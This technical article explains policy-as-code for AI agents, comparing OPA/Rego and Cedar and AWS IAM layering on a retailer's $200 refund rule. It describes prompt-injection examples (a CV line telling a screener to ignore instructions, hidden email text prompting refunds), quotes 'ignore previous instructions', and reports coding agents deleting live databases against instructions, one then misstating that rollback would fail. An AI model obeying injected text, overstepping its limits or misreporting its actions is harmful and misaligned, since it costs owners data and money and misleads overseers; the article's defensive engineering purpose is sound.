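# Policy-as-Code for Enterprise AI Agents

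## What is policy-as-code, and why apply it to AI agents?

Policy-as-code is the practice of writing an organisation's rules as files that software can read and enforce. Engineers keep the files in version control, which records who changed what and when. Colleagues review each change, and automated tests run before a new version takes effect. Companies first used such rules to govern servers and networks, and now also use them to govern AI agents, which are language models that run in a loop and act through software tools. A program outside the model checks each action the agent proposes against the rules and allows or blocks it.

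### How an agent acts

Take a retailer with a customer-service agent that can look up orders, issue refunds and send email. The retailer has one rule about money: refund agents may refund amounts under $200. (The rule comes from Amazon Web Services, or AWS, the cloud company, which used it as a sample in a December 2025 product announcement, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore adds quality evaluations and policy controls*.)

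A customer writes that a blender arrived broken and asks for a refund. The application, the ordinary program around the model, sends the model this message with a list of tools and the arguments each takes. The model then outputs either a reply to the customer or a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments. Here it might call the refund tool with an order number and an amount. The application runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model, which outputs the next call or a final reply. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes this loop for Claude models. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes much the same loop and lists refunding a lost order as one example of what a tool could do.

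"The model never runs anything on its own," as Anthropic puts it. A language model outputs text, and money moves only when another program reads that text and calls the payment system. Before that call, a program that is not a language model can inspect the exact tool name and arguments. It is much easier to impose a limit there than on the agent's goal, because a goal such as "treat customers fairly" needs interpretation, while a program can simply compare a payment of 750 with a limit of 200.

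Many companies connect agents to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that lets an agent list a server's tools and call them. Because the calls share one format, a single checking program can read calls to many tools.

### Where the idea came from

The oldest idea in policy-as-code is the separation of deciding from enforcing. XACML, an access-control standard from the early 2000s, had one component decide on a request and another allow or block it. The engineering blog post *Policy-as-Code for Agents* (tianpan.co) notes that cloud permission systems follow the same pattern.

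The "code" part came from infrastructure management. In the 2010s companies began to describe their servers and networks in files and let software build them, which meant that one bad file could do a lot of damage quickly. In September 2017 HashiCorp, which makes the popular infrastructure tool Terraform, released a rule framework named Sentinel and told customers to treat policy "like an application". Terraform first produces a plan that lists its proposed changes, and Sentinel checks the plan before Terraform applies them. One sample rule refuses any resource that lacks tags, and another allows changes to a configuration store only during business hours. HashiCorp's *Why Policy as Code?* also argues that codified rules speed up work by doing away with ticket queues, without giving up enforcement.

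Kubernetes, the standard system for running software across many machines, has a similar gap, where it can pass each proposed change to an outside program before accepting it. Nirmata's *Level up your Kubernetes security automation with Policy as Code* (2025) describes this mechanism, called an admission webhook. Nirmata maintains Kyverno, one of the policy engines that plug in at that point; Open Policy Agent is another. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) hosts all three projects. Its *PaC in the cloud native landscape* (2025) gives everyday examples of how teams use these engines, such as a rule that makes sure every workload carries the labels that monitoring needs. Checking changes this way is routine for infrastructure. Kyverno reached "graduated" status, the foundation's highest level of maturity, in March 2026, according to CNCF's *Kyverno reaches graduation after demonstrating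 broad enterprise adoption* (2026).

An agent's tool call resembles a Terraform plan in that both are structured proposals that another program will carry out. But a person wrote the Terraform file, and a colleague could read it beforehand. An agent composes its calls at run time, partly from text that strangers wrote.

### Why a rule in the prompt is weak

The simplest way to limit an agent is to state the limit in its prompt, the standing instructions sent to the model with every request. The retailer could write "never refund $200 or more" there, and much of the time this would work. But the model receives the rule as text, in the same stream as the customer's email and tool outputs.

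In a prompt injection attack, someone plants text in data the agent reads, and the model treats it as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's screening system to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate. SQL injection is an older attack, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers fixed it by keeping commands and data apart. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next token, or chunk of text, from all the text so far.

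Developers can train models to give instructions priority, or mark which passages are data. David C thinks such measures make attacks harder but suspects that nobody will ever completely fix the vulnerability. The resulting advice is to design for the worst case, in which an attacker can use every tool the agent has, and to constrain the system's actions with deterministic safeguards that do not rely on a language model.

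*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) argues that a prompt rule relies on the same model to read untrusted data and to enforce its own limits, so a successful injection can also disable the enforcement. The paper cites evaluations in which a model's refusal in words did not reliably predict whether it would make the forbidden call. In the paper's main comparison, prompted agents with no outside enforcement exposed protected data or completed a forbidden action in 57.6% of trials. The team has an interest in this result because it works at Redpanda, a data company that builds an outside enforcement system, but the argument about prompt rules does not depend on the figure.

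A prompt rule can also fail without an attacker. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with Replit's coding agent and had declared a freeze on changes. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) reports that the agent deleted the live database anyway, despite explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval, wiping data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. According to SaaStr's *Replit's new release address most of the challenges we hit vibe coding*, the instructions that failed to stop the agent from changing code during the freeze included eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data.

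Most of the detail comes from Lemkin's side. The agent later said it had "panicked", but that statement is generated text and poor evidence of why it ran the commands. However, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable, and how it happened is fairly clear. The freeze existed only as an instruction in the conversation, while the agent's session had direct access to the live database. SaaStr writes that Replit's architecture had no way to enforce a freeze.

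Replit responded by splitting the database in two rather than rewording the instruction. Replit's *Development and production* now describes agent sessions as connected to the development copy, where a stray delete command affects only test data. This is a coarse limit that doesn't enforce the freeze itself. A policy rule could have done that directly by refusing every write to the live database while the freeze was on. HashiCorp's business-hours rule from 2017 is nearly the same.

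Such cases still occur with newer models. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database and backups of a small software company, PocketOS, with a single call to the company's cloud provider, as Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reported. It is less clear here that the agent broke an instruction. According to TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, the rule it later cited forbade destructive commands in git, a version-control program. Deleting storage at a cloud provider is not a git command, so the written rule may not have covered the case, a defect that rules in code can also have.

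### Training, filtering and authorising

Policy-as-code is a form of authorisation. It checks each action an agent proposes to determine whether this caller may make this call with these arguments, and it gives the same answer to the same request every time. It is easy to confuse with training and filtering, which are also used to control agents. Training changes the model itself, so that it is less likely to propose a bad refund. Filtering inspects text. For example, a filter might search incoming email for "ignore previous instructions" or remove a card number from a reply.

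Training only changes how likely an agent is to break a rule, and a new model version or a cleverer prompt can reverse that change. A filter that looks for known attacks has to anticipate their wording, and David C warns that an attacker can rephrase endlessly. An authorisation check on the amount does not depend on wording, because the number in the tool call is still 750 however moving the story in the email is.

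A customer who reads "I cannot help with that" cannot tell whether the model declined or the policy engine refused. These are very different events for the retailer, as tianpan.co points out. If the model declined, the refund might have gone through with different phrasing, whereas a refusal by the engine means the rule worked, and the engine's log can show it.

Authorisation is narrow, though, and doesn't establish whether the blender was really broken. An agent can comply with every rule about amounts and still refund $150 to a liar or send a rude email. For those failures, the retailer still depends on training, filtering and people.

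It could also enforce the limit without policy-as-code. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* reviews the alternatives, though AWS sells a replacement for them. A fixed workflow removes the flexibility that made an agent attractive. Human approval of every step tires people until they approve requests without checking them. The strongest alternative is a check inside the refund tool's own code, which would stop a $750 refund just as reliably. AWS concedes that such checks are more robust than prompts, but objects that they become hard to audit once they are scattered across many tools. That seems right, but it is an argument about maintenance, so it is weak for one tool with one limit and becomes strong when there are dozens of tools and compliance staff need to read and change the rules.

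### One refund, step by step

Suppose the model proposes to refund $750. AWS's *Policy integration* includes a test message like this, an MCP call to a refund tool for order 12346 with the reason "Defective product". An enforcement point stops the call before it reaches the payment system, gets a decision from a policy engine, and carries out that decision. The policy engine is a program that takes a request and a set of rules and returns "allow" or "deny".

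The engine sees the request in a standard form:

| Part | What it identifies | In this request |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | Who is asking | A signed-in user with the role "refund-agent" |
| Action | What they want to do | Process a refund |
| Resource | What they want to do it to | The gateway in front of the retailer's tools |
| Context | The details of the call | Order 12346, $750, "Defective product" |

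The retailer's rule, written here in plain words rather than in a policy language such as AWS's Cedar, has matching parts:

```
permit when
    principal   has the role "refund-agent"
    action      is "process refund"
    resource    is the retailer's gateway
    amount      is below 200
```

AWS's *Policy schema constraints* makes every tool an action and always treats the gateway, the network checkpoint between the agent and its tools, as the resource. Most people would expect the resource to be the order, but the order number is passed with the other arguments. Other systems are designed differently. Millstone and colleagues translate each call so that the resource is the thing the call acts on, such as a collection of issues in a project tracker.

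The source of each fact also matters. The model supplies the amount, but the role comes from a signed login token that the model cannot alter. If the model filled in the role too, an injected instruction could make it enter "refund-agent". OpenAI gives developers related advice, mainly to make tool calls more reliable. It says that if the application already knows the order number, the application's code should supply it rather than have the model fill it in.

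The request matches the rule's role and action, but $750 is not below $200, so the rule does not apply. No rule forbids the refund either, but the engine still refuses it because it refuses every request that no rule permits. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* describes this behavior, called default deny, as the starting state of its system. The drawback is that the retailer must also write rules permitting the agent to look up orders and send emails, since the refund rule allows neither. The benefit is that if a developer adds a discount tool next month, the agent cannot use it until someone permits it.

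The enforcement point withholds the call and returns a refusal to the model as the tool's result, and the loop continues. The model's next output might be a message telling the customer that a person will look into it, or a proposed refund of $199, which the engine would permit. If an attacker's hidden text prompted the request, the attacker would then get $199 instead of $750. The rule limits the loss from that one call but does not prevent the attack.

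Even the cap depends on complete mediation, the condition that every relevant action passes through the enforcement point. AWS's gateway checks only the calls that go through it, so a developer who gives the agent a direct password to the payment system lets it bypass the gateway. A check inside the retailer's application would also come too late for certain tools that Anthropic runs on its own servers, including web search and code execution, because they have usually finished by the time the application receives the response.

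## How does a policy engine reach a decision?

Two of the best-known open-source policy engines are Open Policy Agent (OPA), which can apply rules to any structured data, and Cedar, which AWS created to handle permissions only.

Either can enforce the retailer's $200 limit, but that rule is too simple to show how they differ. Suppose the retailer also bans all refunds on orders more than 90 days old. The two rules can now conflict, because a $150 refund on an old order is under the limit but banned. The engine also needs the order's age, which is not in the model's tool call.

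### Open Policy Agent

OPA has no built-in notion of a user or a refund. It accepts any document in JSON, a common text format for structured data, and rules read that document under the name `input`. For a $150 refund, the enforcement point might send this:

```json
{
  "user": {"role": "refund-agent"},
  "action": "process_refund",
  "resource": "retail-gateway",
  "arguments": {"order_id": "12346", "amount": 150},
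  "order": {"age_days": 12}
}
```

The retailer chose these field names, and OPA would accept any others. Rules can also read data loaded into the engine beforehand, such as a table of employees and their roles. OPA keeps this data in memory by default, and Open Policy Agent's *Policy Performance* estimates that 8 MB of permission records takes up about 160 MB once loaded. That is fine for a staff list but awkward for a record of every order a retailer has shipped. In this example, the enforcement point therefore looks up the order and adds its age to the input.

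Authors write the rules in Rego, a language descended from Datalog, an older logic language for querying databases. A Rego author states which conditions must hold, and the engine works out how to check them. The refund policy could look like this:

```rego
package refunds

default allow := false

allow if {
    permitted
    not forbidden
}

permitted if {
    input.user.role == "refund-agent"
    input.action == "process_refund"
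    input.resource == "retail-gateway"
    input.arguments.amount < 200
}

forbidden if {
    input.action == "process_refund"
    input.order.age_days > 90
}
```

The enforcement point queries the value of `allow` in the `refunds` package. Open Policy Agent's *Policy Language* explains that a rule holds only if every line inside its braces is true. When two rules have the same name, either one is enough. To find the value of `allow`, OPA evaluates `permitted` and `forbidden`. Both only compare fixed fields here, but a line such as `some role in input.user.roles` would make OPA search a list of roles for one that satisfies the rest of the rule.

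When a Rego rule's conditions fail, the rule is undefined, which means it has no value, not even false. For an order 12 days old, `12 > 90` is false, so `forbidden` is undefined. The keyword `not` succeeds on an undefined rule, so `not forbidden` holds and the refund can go ahead. Replacing `not forbidden` with the similar-looking `forbidden != true` would make the policy refuse every refund, because any comparison with an undefined value is itself undefined.

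The line `default allow := false` deals with the same problem. Without it, a $250 refund would leave `allow` undefined and OPA would return no decision. The outcome would then depend on the enforcement point's code, and code that blocks a call only when the answer is false would let the refund through. With the default, OPA returns false whenever no `allow` rule succeeds. The default does not cover errors, so it is safer for the enforcement point to let a call through only when the answer is exactly true.

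A policy author can easily cause such an error by adding the ban as one more rule, `allow := false if input.order.age_days > 90`, next to a rule that makes `allow` true for small refunds. For a $150 refund on an old order, `allow` would then be both true and false, and OPA would return an error instead of `false`.

### Cedar

In Cedar, the principal, action, resource and context of a request are part of the language. So are the two kinds of rule, `permit` and `forbid`. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, set out the design; most of them worked at AWS. The refund rule and the ban look like this:

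```cedar
permit (
    principal in Role::"refund-agent",
    action == Action::"process_refund",
    resource == Gateway::"retail"
) when { context.amount < 200 };

forbid (
    principal,
    action == Action::"process_refund",
    resource
) when { context.order_age_days > 90 };
```

The part in parentheses limits which requests a rule applies to, and `when` adds conditions. In the ban, `principal` and `resource` have no constraints, so the rule covers every user and resource. The test `principal in Role::"refund-agent"` is true for a user who belongs to that role directly or through a group inside it. Cedar's ordinary numbers are integers, so a real policy would express amounts in cents or use the separate decimal type.

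A Cedar policy can also have a schema, a file that declares what kinds of users, resources and actions exist and what type each field has:

```cedar
entity Role;
entity User in [Role];
entity Gateway;
action process_refund appliesTo {
    principal: [User],
    resource: [Gateway],
    context: { amount: Long, order_age_days: Long }
};
```

A program called the validator compares the rules with the schema before anyone deploys them. It catches misspelled field names, comparisons between numbers and text, and actions applied to the wrong kind of resource. Validation is optional, but skipping it is risky, as explained below.

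To decide a request, Cedar first narrows the rules down to those whose principal and resource could match. It evaluates each of these on its own and collects the ones whose conditions are true. If S is that collection, the decision is:

```
Allow   if S contains at least one permit and no forbid
Deny    otherwise
```

An empty S contains no permit, so the engine denies the request by default. A single forbid overrides any number of permits. The order of the rules in the file doesn't affect the decision, which removes a common source of mistakes in older systems such as firewalls, where the first matching rule decides the outcome. AWS notes that its cloud permission system has the same properties.

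Cutler and colleagues proved the main properties in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. They proved them for a model of Cedar, but the engine that companies run is a separate program written in Rust. The developers therefore feed random rules and requests to both and compare the answers. This testing had found nearly two dozen bugs by the time of the paper. Together, the proof and the testing are unusually strong evidence that the engine applies its rules correctly, though they don't show whether the retailer wrote the right rules.

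Cedar rules cannot loop, read files, call the network or change anything, and according to AWS, no policy can refer to another. Evaluation therefore always finishes, and the same request with the same data and rules always gets the same answer. A Rego rule, by contrast, can read the clock or fetch data over the network, so its answer to the same request may change. Cedar also keeps no record of earlier requests, so it would allow ten refunds of $150 in a row unless the application added a running total to the context and a rule checked it.

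### Four refund requests

Both versions of the policy give the same decisions on these requests:

| Refund | User's role | Order age | Does the permission hold? | Does the ban apply? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $150 | refund-agent | 12 days | Yes | No | Allow |
| $250 | refund-agent | 12 days | No, amount too high | No | Deny |
| $150 | none | 12 days | No, role missing | No | Deny |
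| $150 | refund-agent | 120 days | Yes | Yes | Deny |

For the $250 refund, `permitted` is undefined in OPA, so `allow` defaults to false. In Cedar, neither rule is true, so the result is Deny. The request without the role fails the same way. For the 120-day-old order, `permitted` and `forbidden` are both true in OPA, so the `not forbidden` condition fails and `allow` stays false. In Cedar, one permit and one forbid apply, and the forbid overrides the permit, so the result is Deny.

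Cedar also returns the identifiers of the rules that determined its decision. For the old order, it returns the identifier of the 90-day ban, so the application can show the customer why the refund failed. For the $250 refund, it returns no identifiers because no rule permitted or forbade the request, so the application cannot determine whether the amount or the role was the problem. A bare `false` from OPA is even less informative, though a Rego author can write extra rules that produce an explanation.

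The engines differ once other people start editing the policy. Suppose a colleague wants supervisors to be able to refund up to $1,000. In Cedar, the colleague adds a `permit`, and the ban applies to it automatically. In Rego, the ban still applies if the colleague adds another `permitted` rule, but another `allow` rule bypasses it, because rules with the same name are alternatives. The split between `permitted` and `forbidden` is only a convention of this policy. Cutler and colleagues object that Rego has no built-in concept of allowing or denying, so each author invents one and later readers have to work it out. They are describing a competitor, but the supervisor example gives their objection some support.

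### When a fact is missing

The table covers only cases where the enforcement point has the order's age. If a database lookup times out or an order has no date, both versions of the policy above allow the refund.

When the field is missing, `input.order.age_days` is undefined in Rego, so `forbidden` is undefined and `not forbidden` succeeds. In Cedar, reading the missing field raises an error, and Cedar skips the rule, as *How We Built Cedar* (2024) and a comment in Cedar's source code both describe. If the skipped rule is a `permit`, the agent loses a permission, which is inconvenient but safe. If it is a `forbid`, the ban no longer applies, and any action the other rules permit goes through.

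The source comment mentions that the developers debated other ways of handling errors. If any error led to a refusal, one broken rule could stop every call an agent makes. Skipping the broken rule avoids this, but it also means that a typo can permanently disable a ban. If someone writes `order_age_day` in the `forbid` rule and never runs the validator, the rule raises an error on every request and never blocks anything. The same typo in the Rego version has the same effect, since a misspelled field is treated as undefined. OPA can check rules against a schema too, although Cutler and colleagues point out that nobody has proved its checker sound.

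Small changes in wording determine what happens when the age is missing:

| How the author writes the 90-day limit | Refund when the age is missing |
|---|---|
| Rego: `forbidden if input.order.age_days > 90`, then `not forbidden` | Allowed |
| Rego: `not input.order.age_days > 90` among the conditions for permission | Refused, or allowed with a newer setting |
| Rego: `input.order.age_days <= 90` among the conditions for permission | Refused |
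| Cedar: `forbid` when the age is over 90 | Allowed |
| Cedar: `forbid` when the age is present and over 90 | Allowed |
| Cedar: `forbid` unless the age is present and at most 90 | Refused |

The "newer setting" dates from May 2026. Until then, an undefined value inside a negated expression made the whole rule fail. Open Policy Agent's release notes call this a long-standing problem and introduce an import, a line at the top of the policy file, that makes `not` succeed instead. The notes recommend the import for any policy that uses `not`. The new behavior is more logical, but here it turns a refusal into an approval, so a team that adopts it should recheck its bans.

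Cedar's validator flags a rule that reads an optional field without first checking that it exists. Adding the check, so that the ban applies when the age is "present and over 90", satisfies the validator and removes the error, but a refund with no known age still goes through. The safe version applies the ban unless the age is known and recent. The blog One Cloud Please uses this form in an example about access from an administrators' network. It also suggests that an application could override an "allow" whenever Cedar reports an error during evaluation.

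A more thorough fix is to make the age a required field, as the schema above does, and reject any request that lacks it before evaluating the rules. The validator's guarantee holds only for requests that match the schema, so someone has to check that they do.

### Facts the model can change

The engine takes every value in the request as given, so each value is only as reliable as the program that supplied it. In the refund request, the model wrote the order number and the amount. The user's role came from the login system, and the age of the order came from the retailer's database.

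A rule can safely use a refund amount written by the model, even if an attacker controls the model, as long as the payment system receives the same number that the engine checked. If the model writes a lower number to satisfy the rule, the customer gets a smaller refund. The stated reason for the refund, "Defective product", is not safe to use in this way because nothing ensures that it is true. If a rule allowed larger refunds for defective products, a manipulated agent could get a larger limit by giving that reason. The same would be true of the order's age if the model supplied it as a tool argument.

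The role needs stronger protection because the rest of the decision depends on it. It comes in a signed login token, which contains claims, such as the user's name and role, and a signature computed with a secret key. Anyone can read the claims, but changing one makes the signature invalid, and a model without the key cannot produce a valid replacement. Open Policy Agent's documentation includes a Rego rule that verifies the signature, decodes the token and checks the role. If the token is malformed, the decoding result is undefined, so the rule fails and the user gets no access. Cedar leaves these checks to the application, which has to establish who the user is before it requests a decision. With either engine, the token should go from the login system to the enforcement point without passing through the model's output.

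The order's age is a subtler case because the model cannot alter the age in the database, but it does write the order number used to look it up. An agent under an attacker's influence could name a more recent order and get a correct age for the wrong purchase. Following OpenAI's advice to let the application supply an order number it already knows would prevent this. Another remedy is a rule that the order must belong to the customer in the conversation, similar to a rule in Cutler and colleagues' example application that gives users full control only over lists they own.

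Inconsistent formatting can also let a forbidden refund through. Suppose the model writes "#12346" and the policy lookup finds no such order. The order's age would be missing, so a carelessly written ban would not apply. The payment system could then drop the "#" and pay the refund. Under Cedar's security guidance, developers should normalize input (convert it to one standard form) before requesting a decision. The payment tool should then receive the same normalized value.

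Text from the model or a customer must also stay out of the rules. Some applications generate policies automatically, for instance to give one user access to one file. The same guidance describes how an attacker can exploit a program that builds such a rule by joining pieces of text. The attacker supplies a fragment that closes the rule early and comments out the remaining conditions, leaving a rule that permits everyone to do everything. This is the policy version of SQL injection. Cedar's remedy is a template with fixed slots that accept only a user or a resource.

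### What Rego can express and what Cedar rules out

Rego can apply a condition to every item in a list. For example, if the refund tool accepts several orders at once, a Rego rule can require that each be at most 90 days old. Cedar, as Cutler and colleagues describe it, can test whether a value belongs to a set but has no general way to examine each item in a list. The application would have to calculate the age of the oldest order and send that to Cedar.

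That freedom allows new mistakes. Suppose a rule is meant to check that all orders are at most 90 days old. If it uses the line `some order in input.orders` followed by `order.age_days <= 90`, it succeeds when just one order is recent enough, however old the others are. OPA's documentation warns about this confusion between "some" and "every", using a policy against bitcoin-mining software as its example. The keyword `every` fixes the mistake, though it also succeeds on an empty list.

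Cedar's designers deliberately left out general loops, which lets a program translate the rules into a logical formula and pass it to a solver. The solver then searches for values that make the formula true. The retailer could ask whether any request that fits the schema would lead to a refund on an order older than 90 days. For the two Cedar rules above, the answer is no. The solver covers all such requests, including combinations nobody thought to test, whereas a test suite could only try a sample. Cutler and colleagues designed the translation so that the solver can always reach an answer, misses no real counterexample and reports no false one. In their experiments, such questions took 75.1 milliseconds on average.

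Nobody can offer the same guarantee for Rego as a whole, because whether two Datalog programs always give the same results is undecidable: no algorithm can answer the question in every case. Tools could still analyze simple Rego policies, and most refund rules are simple. But the policy author would have to choose to stay within a restricted part of Rego, whereas Cedar enforces the restriction.

Cedar's limits seem to matter little for rules about roles, amounts and dates, and its built-in `forbid` prevents some serious mistakes. Rego looks like the better choice when a rule has to inspect complicated data structures, such as a long infrastructure plan, or when a company already uses OPA for its servers and has people who read Rego well.

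### Speed

Either engine is fast enough that evaluating a rule adds almost nothing to the time an agent takes. Cutler and colleagues compared them on three sample applications, with 100,000 random requests for each measurement. One application imitated the sharing rules of Google Drive, in which access to a folder also gives access to what is inside it. The table shows those results together with a measurement from OPA's own documentation, in microseconds (millionths of a second):

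| Test | Engine | Median | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| File sharing, 5 each of users, groups, documents and folders | Cedar | 4.0 | under 10 |
| File sharing, 50 of each | Cedar | 5.0 | under 10 |
| File sharing, 5 of each | OPA | 76 | 391 |
| File sharing, 50 of each | OPA | 676 | 1,933 |
| OPA's sample role policy | OPA | 35.8 | 134 |

Cedar was between 43 and 81 times faster than OPA on the three applications, averaged over the different sizes. The comparison favors Cedar because all three applications depend on chains of membership, such as a user in a group inside another group. Cedar has a built-in operator for these, while the Rego versions had to search the chain again on each request. Cutler and colleagues acknowledge that working out the memberships beforehand would help Rego a great deal, but would move part of the logic out of the policy. They also used OPA version 0.61,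 and the project has since moved to 1.x releases.

The refund policy has no such chains, so OPA's figure for its role policy is probably the better guide. 36 microseconds is a small fraction of the roughly 1 millisecond that Open Policy Agent gives as a typical budget for deciding on a call between two services. None of these figures includes loading the rules or sending the request over a network. The retailer would probably spend longer looking up the order's age than evaluating either policy, and the model often takes seconds to produce its next output.

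### Who maintains the engines

Cedar, like OPA, now belongs to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), whose project levels are, from lowest to highest, Sandbox, Incubating and Graduated. OPA entered the Sandbox in April 2018 and moved up to Incubating a year later. It graduated in February 2021, according to CNCF's *Cloud Native Computing Foundation Announces Open Policy Agent Graduation* (2021), which lists Goldman Sachs and Netflix among the organizations that used it in production.

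In August 2025, OPA's creators announced that they were joining Apple, a heavy user of the engine, along with many colleagues from Styra, the company that had sold a commercial version. They promised in the Open Policy Agent announcement that the license and the project's governance would not change, and the same people remained maintainers under a new employer. Open Policy Agent's *opa* (2026), a package page from February 2026, still lists the project as graduated.

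The foundation accepted Cedar much later, on 8 October 2025, at the Sandbox level, according to CNCF's *Cedar*. AWS's *Cedar Joins CNCF as a Sandbox Project* names Cloudflare and MongoDB among its adopters and maintainers and describes a plan to advance to Incubation and then graduate. An AWS manager still leads the team that develops and maintains the language, so a company that chooses Cedar today depends more on one vendor than the project's place in a neutral foundation might suggest. Cedar's low rank mostly reflects how recently it joined rather than the quality of its engine, which has had more formal checking than OPA.

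## What can cloud permissions limit, and whose permissions does an agent use?

Cloud providers already run their own policy engines. On AWS, a request to read a file, call a function or delete a database goes through identity and access management (IAM), which allows or refuses it. IAM rules apply to an agent working on AWS even if whoever wrote them never thought about agents, so a company can start limiting agents there without buying anything new.

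### How AWS evaluates a request

IAM breaks a request into the same parts as Cedar, and AWS's *Processing the request context* lists the time of day and the user's department among the facts a condition can test. Like Cedar, IAM denies requests by default, and an explicit Deny overrides any Allow.

However, a single permit is enough in Cedar, while in IAM several kinds of policy can each set a ceiling, and different people usually write them:

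- **Organization policies** set the most that anyone can do in the accounts a company owns.
- **A permissions boundary** sets the most that one user or role can do. A role is an identity that a person or program takes on temporarily.
- **An identity policy** grants a user or role its actual permissions.
- **A session policy** narrows those permissions for one temporary session. The program that starts the session supplies it.

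A policy that sets the maximum permissions a user can have does not grant those permissions. In AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities*, a user named Shirley has a boundary that allows three services and an identity policy that only lets her create users, which is an action in a fourth service. Because the two policies don't overlap, Shirley can't do anything.

For an agent running under a role, the effective permission is therefore an intersection:

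```
effective permission =
      organization policies
    ∩ permissions boundary
    ∩ identity policy
    ∩ session policy
    minus anything an explicit Deny covers
```

If a company sets no boundary or session policy, that line drops out.

Suppose the retailer's refund tool runs on Lambda, AWS's service for running small programs on request, and its orders are in DynamoDB, an AWS database. The security team forbids deleting tables in any of the company's accounts. An administrator gives the agent's role a boundary that covers only Lambda and DynamoDB. A developer in a hurry then writes an identity policy that lets the role call the refund function, do anything in DynamoDB and create users. The application starts each session with a policy that allows it only to call the refund function and read orders.

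| Request | Organization | Boundary | Identity policy | Session policy | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call the refund function | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allow |
| Read an order | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allow |
| Change an order | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Not allowed | Deny |
| Create a user | Allowed | Not allowed | Allowed | Not allowed | Deny |
| Delete the orders table | Explicit Deny | Allowed | Allowed | Not allowed | Deny |

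IAM first checks all the policies for an explicit Deny (AWS, 2025), so the request to delete the table fails immediately. If it finds none, it looks for an Allow in each layer. The developer's policy was far too broad, but the other layers limited the access it granted.

Boundaries also let a company delegate safely. In another of AWS's examples, an administrator lets a colleague create new users only if he attaches a particular boundary to them. When the colleague forgets the boundary, IAM blocks the new user's creation until he adds it. A retailer could use the same arrangement to let developers create roles for new agents.

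Policies attached to some resources are one important exception to the intersection. They name who may use the resource, and they can grant access that a boundary leaves out. In AWS's example, an employee's boundary does not mention the service that stores passwords and keys, but he can still read one secret because that secret's policy names him. A resource policy that names an agent's session directly also bypasses the boundary and the session policy, but one that names only the agent's role does not. An explicit Deny blocks access in all these cases, so if an agent must never do something, the company should deny it outright rather than just leave it off the list of permitted actions.

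### What IAM can check in a refund

IAM can control whether the agent may call the refund function, but not how much it may refund. AWS lists the conditions specific to such a call: tags on the function, a token from the event source, and whether the call came through the function's web address. None of them contains the data the caller passes to the function, so a rule that allows a $150 refund also allows a $750 one. An IAM rule could restrict refunds to office hours, because the request context includes the time.

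The retailer could work around this by splitting the tool into two functions, one of which rejects any amount of $200 or more, and using IAM to control who may call each function. That is a reasonable design for one limit, but it puts the limit back in the tool's own code.

Some services let IAM policies check part of a request. AWS's *Using IAM policy conditions for fine-grained access control* describes DynamoDB rules that restrict a user to rows whose key matches the user's ID, or to certain columns. The column rule is easy to get wrong because it checks only the columns that a request names. A read that names none returns every column, unless a second condition requires the caller to name the columns it wants.

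If the orders table uses the customer's ID as its key, and the application supplies that ID, the retailer can limit the agent to one customer's orders. AWS describes a similar design, in which a tag from the user's login token becomes part of the temporary credentials the agent uses to read DynamoDB. With either design, the agent could still pick the wrong one of that customer's orders.

### Borrowed, shared and separate identities

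All of these rules depend on who the principal is, which is a design choice when an agent is involved. Suppose two employees use the agent to handle complaints. One may issue refunds, but the other, a trainee, may not.

The simplest design gives the agent the employee's own login token. The trainee's agent then can't issue refunds, which is correct. But the refund service can't distinguish the agent from the employee, and the agent can use every system the employee can. Millstone and colleagues point out that the agent gets the employee's access but doesn't share their working habits. An employee opens one record at a time and chooses what to copy elsewhere, while an agent can read every record the employee has access to, including any instructions an attacker has hidden there.

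A second design runs the agent under a shared service account, an account that belongs to a program. The refund service receives the same account name whoever is asking, so the trainee can get a refund through the agent unless the application itself checks the trainee's permissions. IAM roles work this way by default. According to AWS, the request context contains the name of the role, not the user who assumed it. In *Implement on-behalf-of token exchange for multi-tenant agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway*, AWS objects that every downstream system has to trust such an agent unconditionally and that the audit trail no longer shows who asked (a later section covers logs).

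A nightly job that no user started can use the program's own account. Google Cloud's *AI Agent Authenticator* explains that Gemini Enterprise agents, by contrast, work closely with a user and so act for that user rather than for themselves.

The third design gives the agent its own identity and a token that names both the agent and the user. The refund service can then require both that the employee is allowed to issue refunds and that the agent is allowed to handle them. This is the best of the three designs for an assistant, but only if the service checks both names. A service that checks only the user's name treats the agent as the user, which brings back the first design's problem.

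### The confused deputy

The trainee who gets a refund through the agent is exploiting what security engineers call a confused deputy, a program that uses its own permissions to act for someone who lacks them.

AWS's *The confused deputy problem* describes a case that involves no AI. A firm, Example Corp, monitors its customers' AWS accounts. Each customer creates a role that Example Corp may use and tells it the role's name, which is not a secret. A second customer then gives Example Corp the first customer's role name and asks for a report. Example Corp has permission to use that role, so it opens the first customer's account on the second customer's behalf.

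To fix this, Example Corp assigns every customer a unique ID and includes the requesting customer's ID whenever it uses a role. The first customer's role accepts only requests that carry the first customer's ID. The second customer can still supply the first customer's role name but can't change the ID that Example Corp sends, so the request fails.

The same approach works for the trainee. If the agent's token identifies the trainee as the person the agent is working for, and neither the trainee nor the model can change that information, the refund service can refuse the request.

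Delegation limits the damage from prompt injection but does not prevent it. An attacker can do at most what the employee could do through that agent. Suppose an authorized employee asks the agent to handle a complaint, and the customer's email contains hidden text that leads the model to issue a refund. The token correctly names the employee and the agent, but the instruction came from the email's author, who has no account and appears nowhere in the request.

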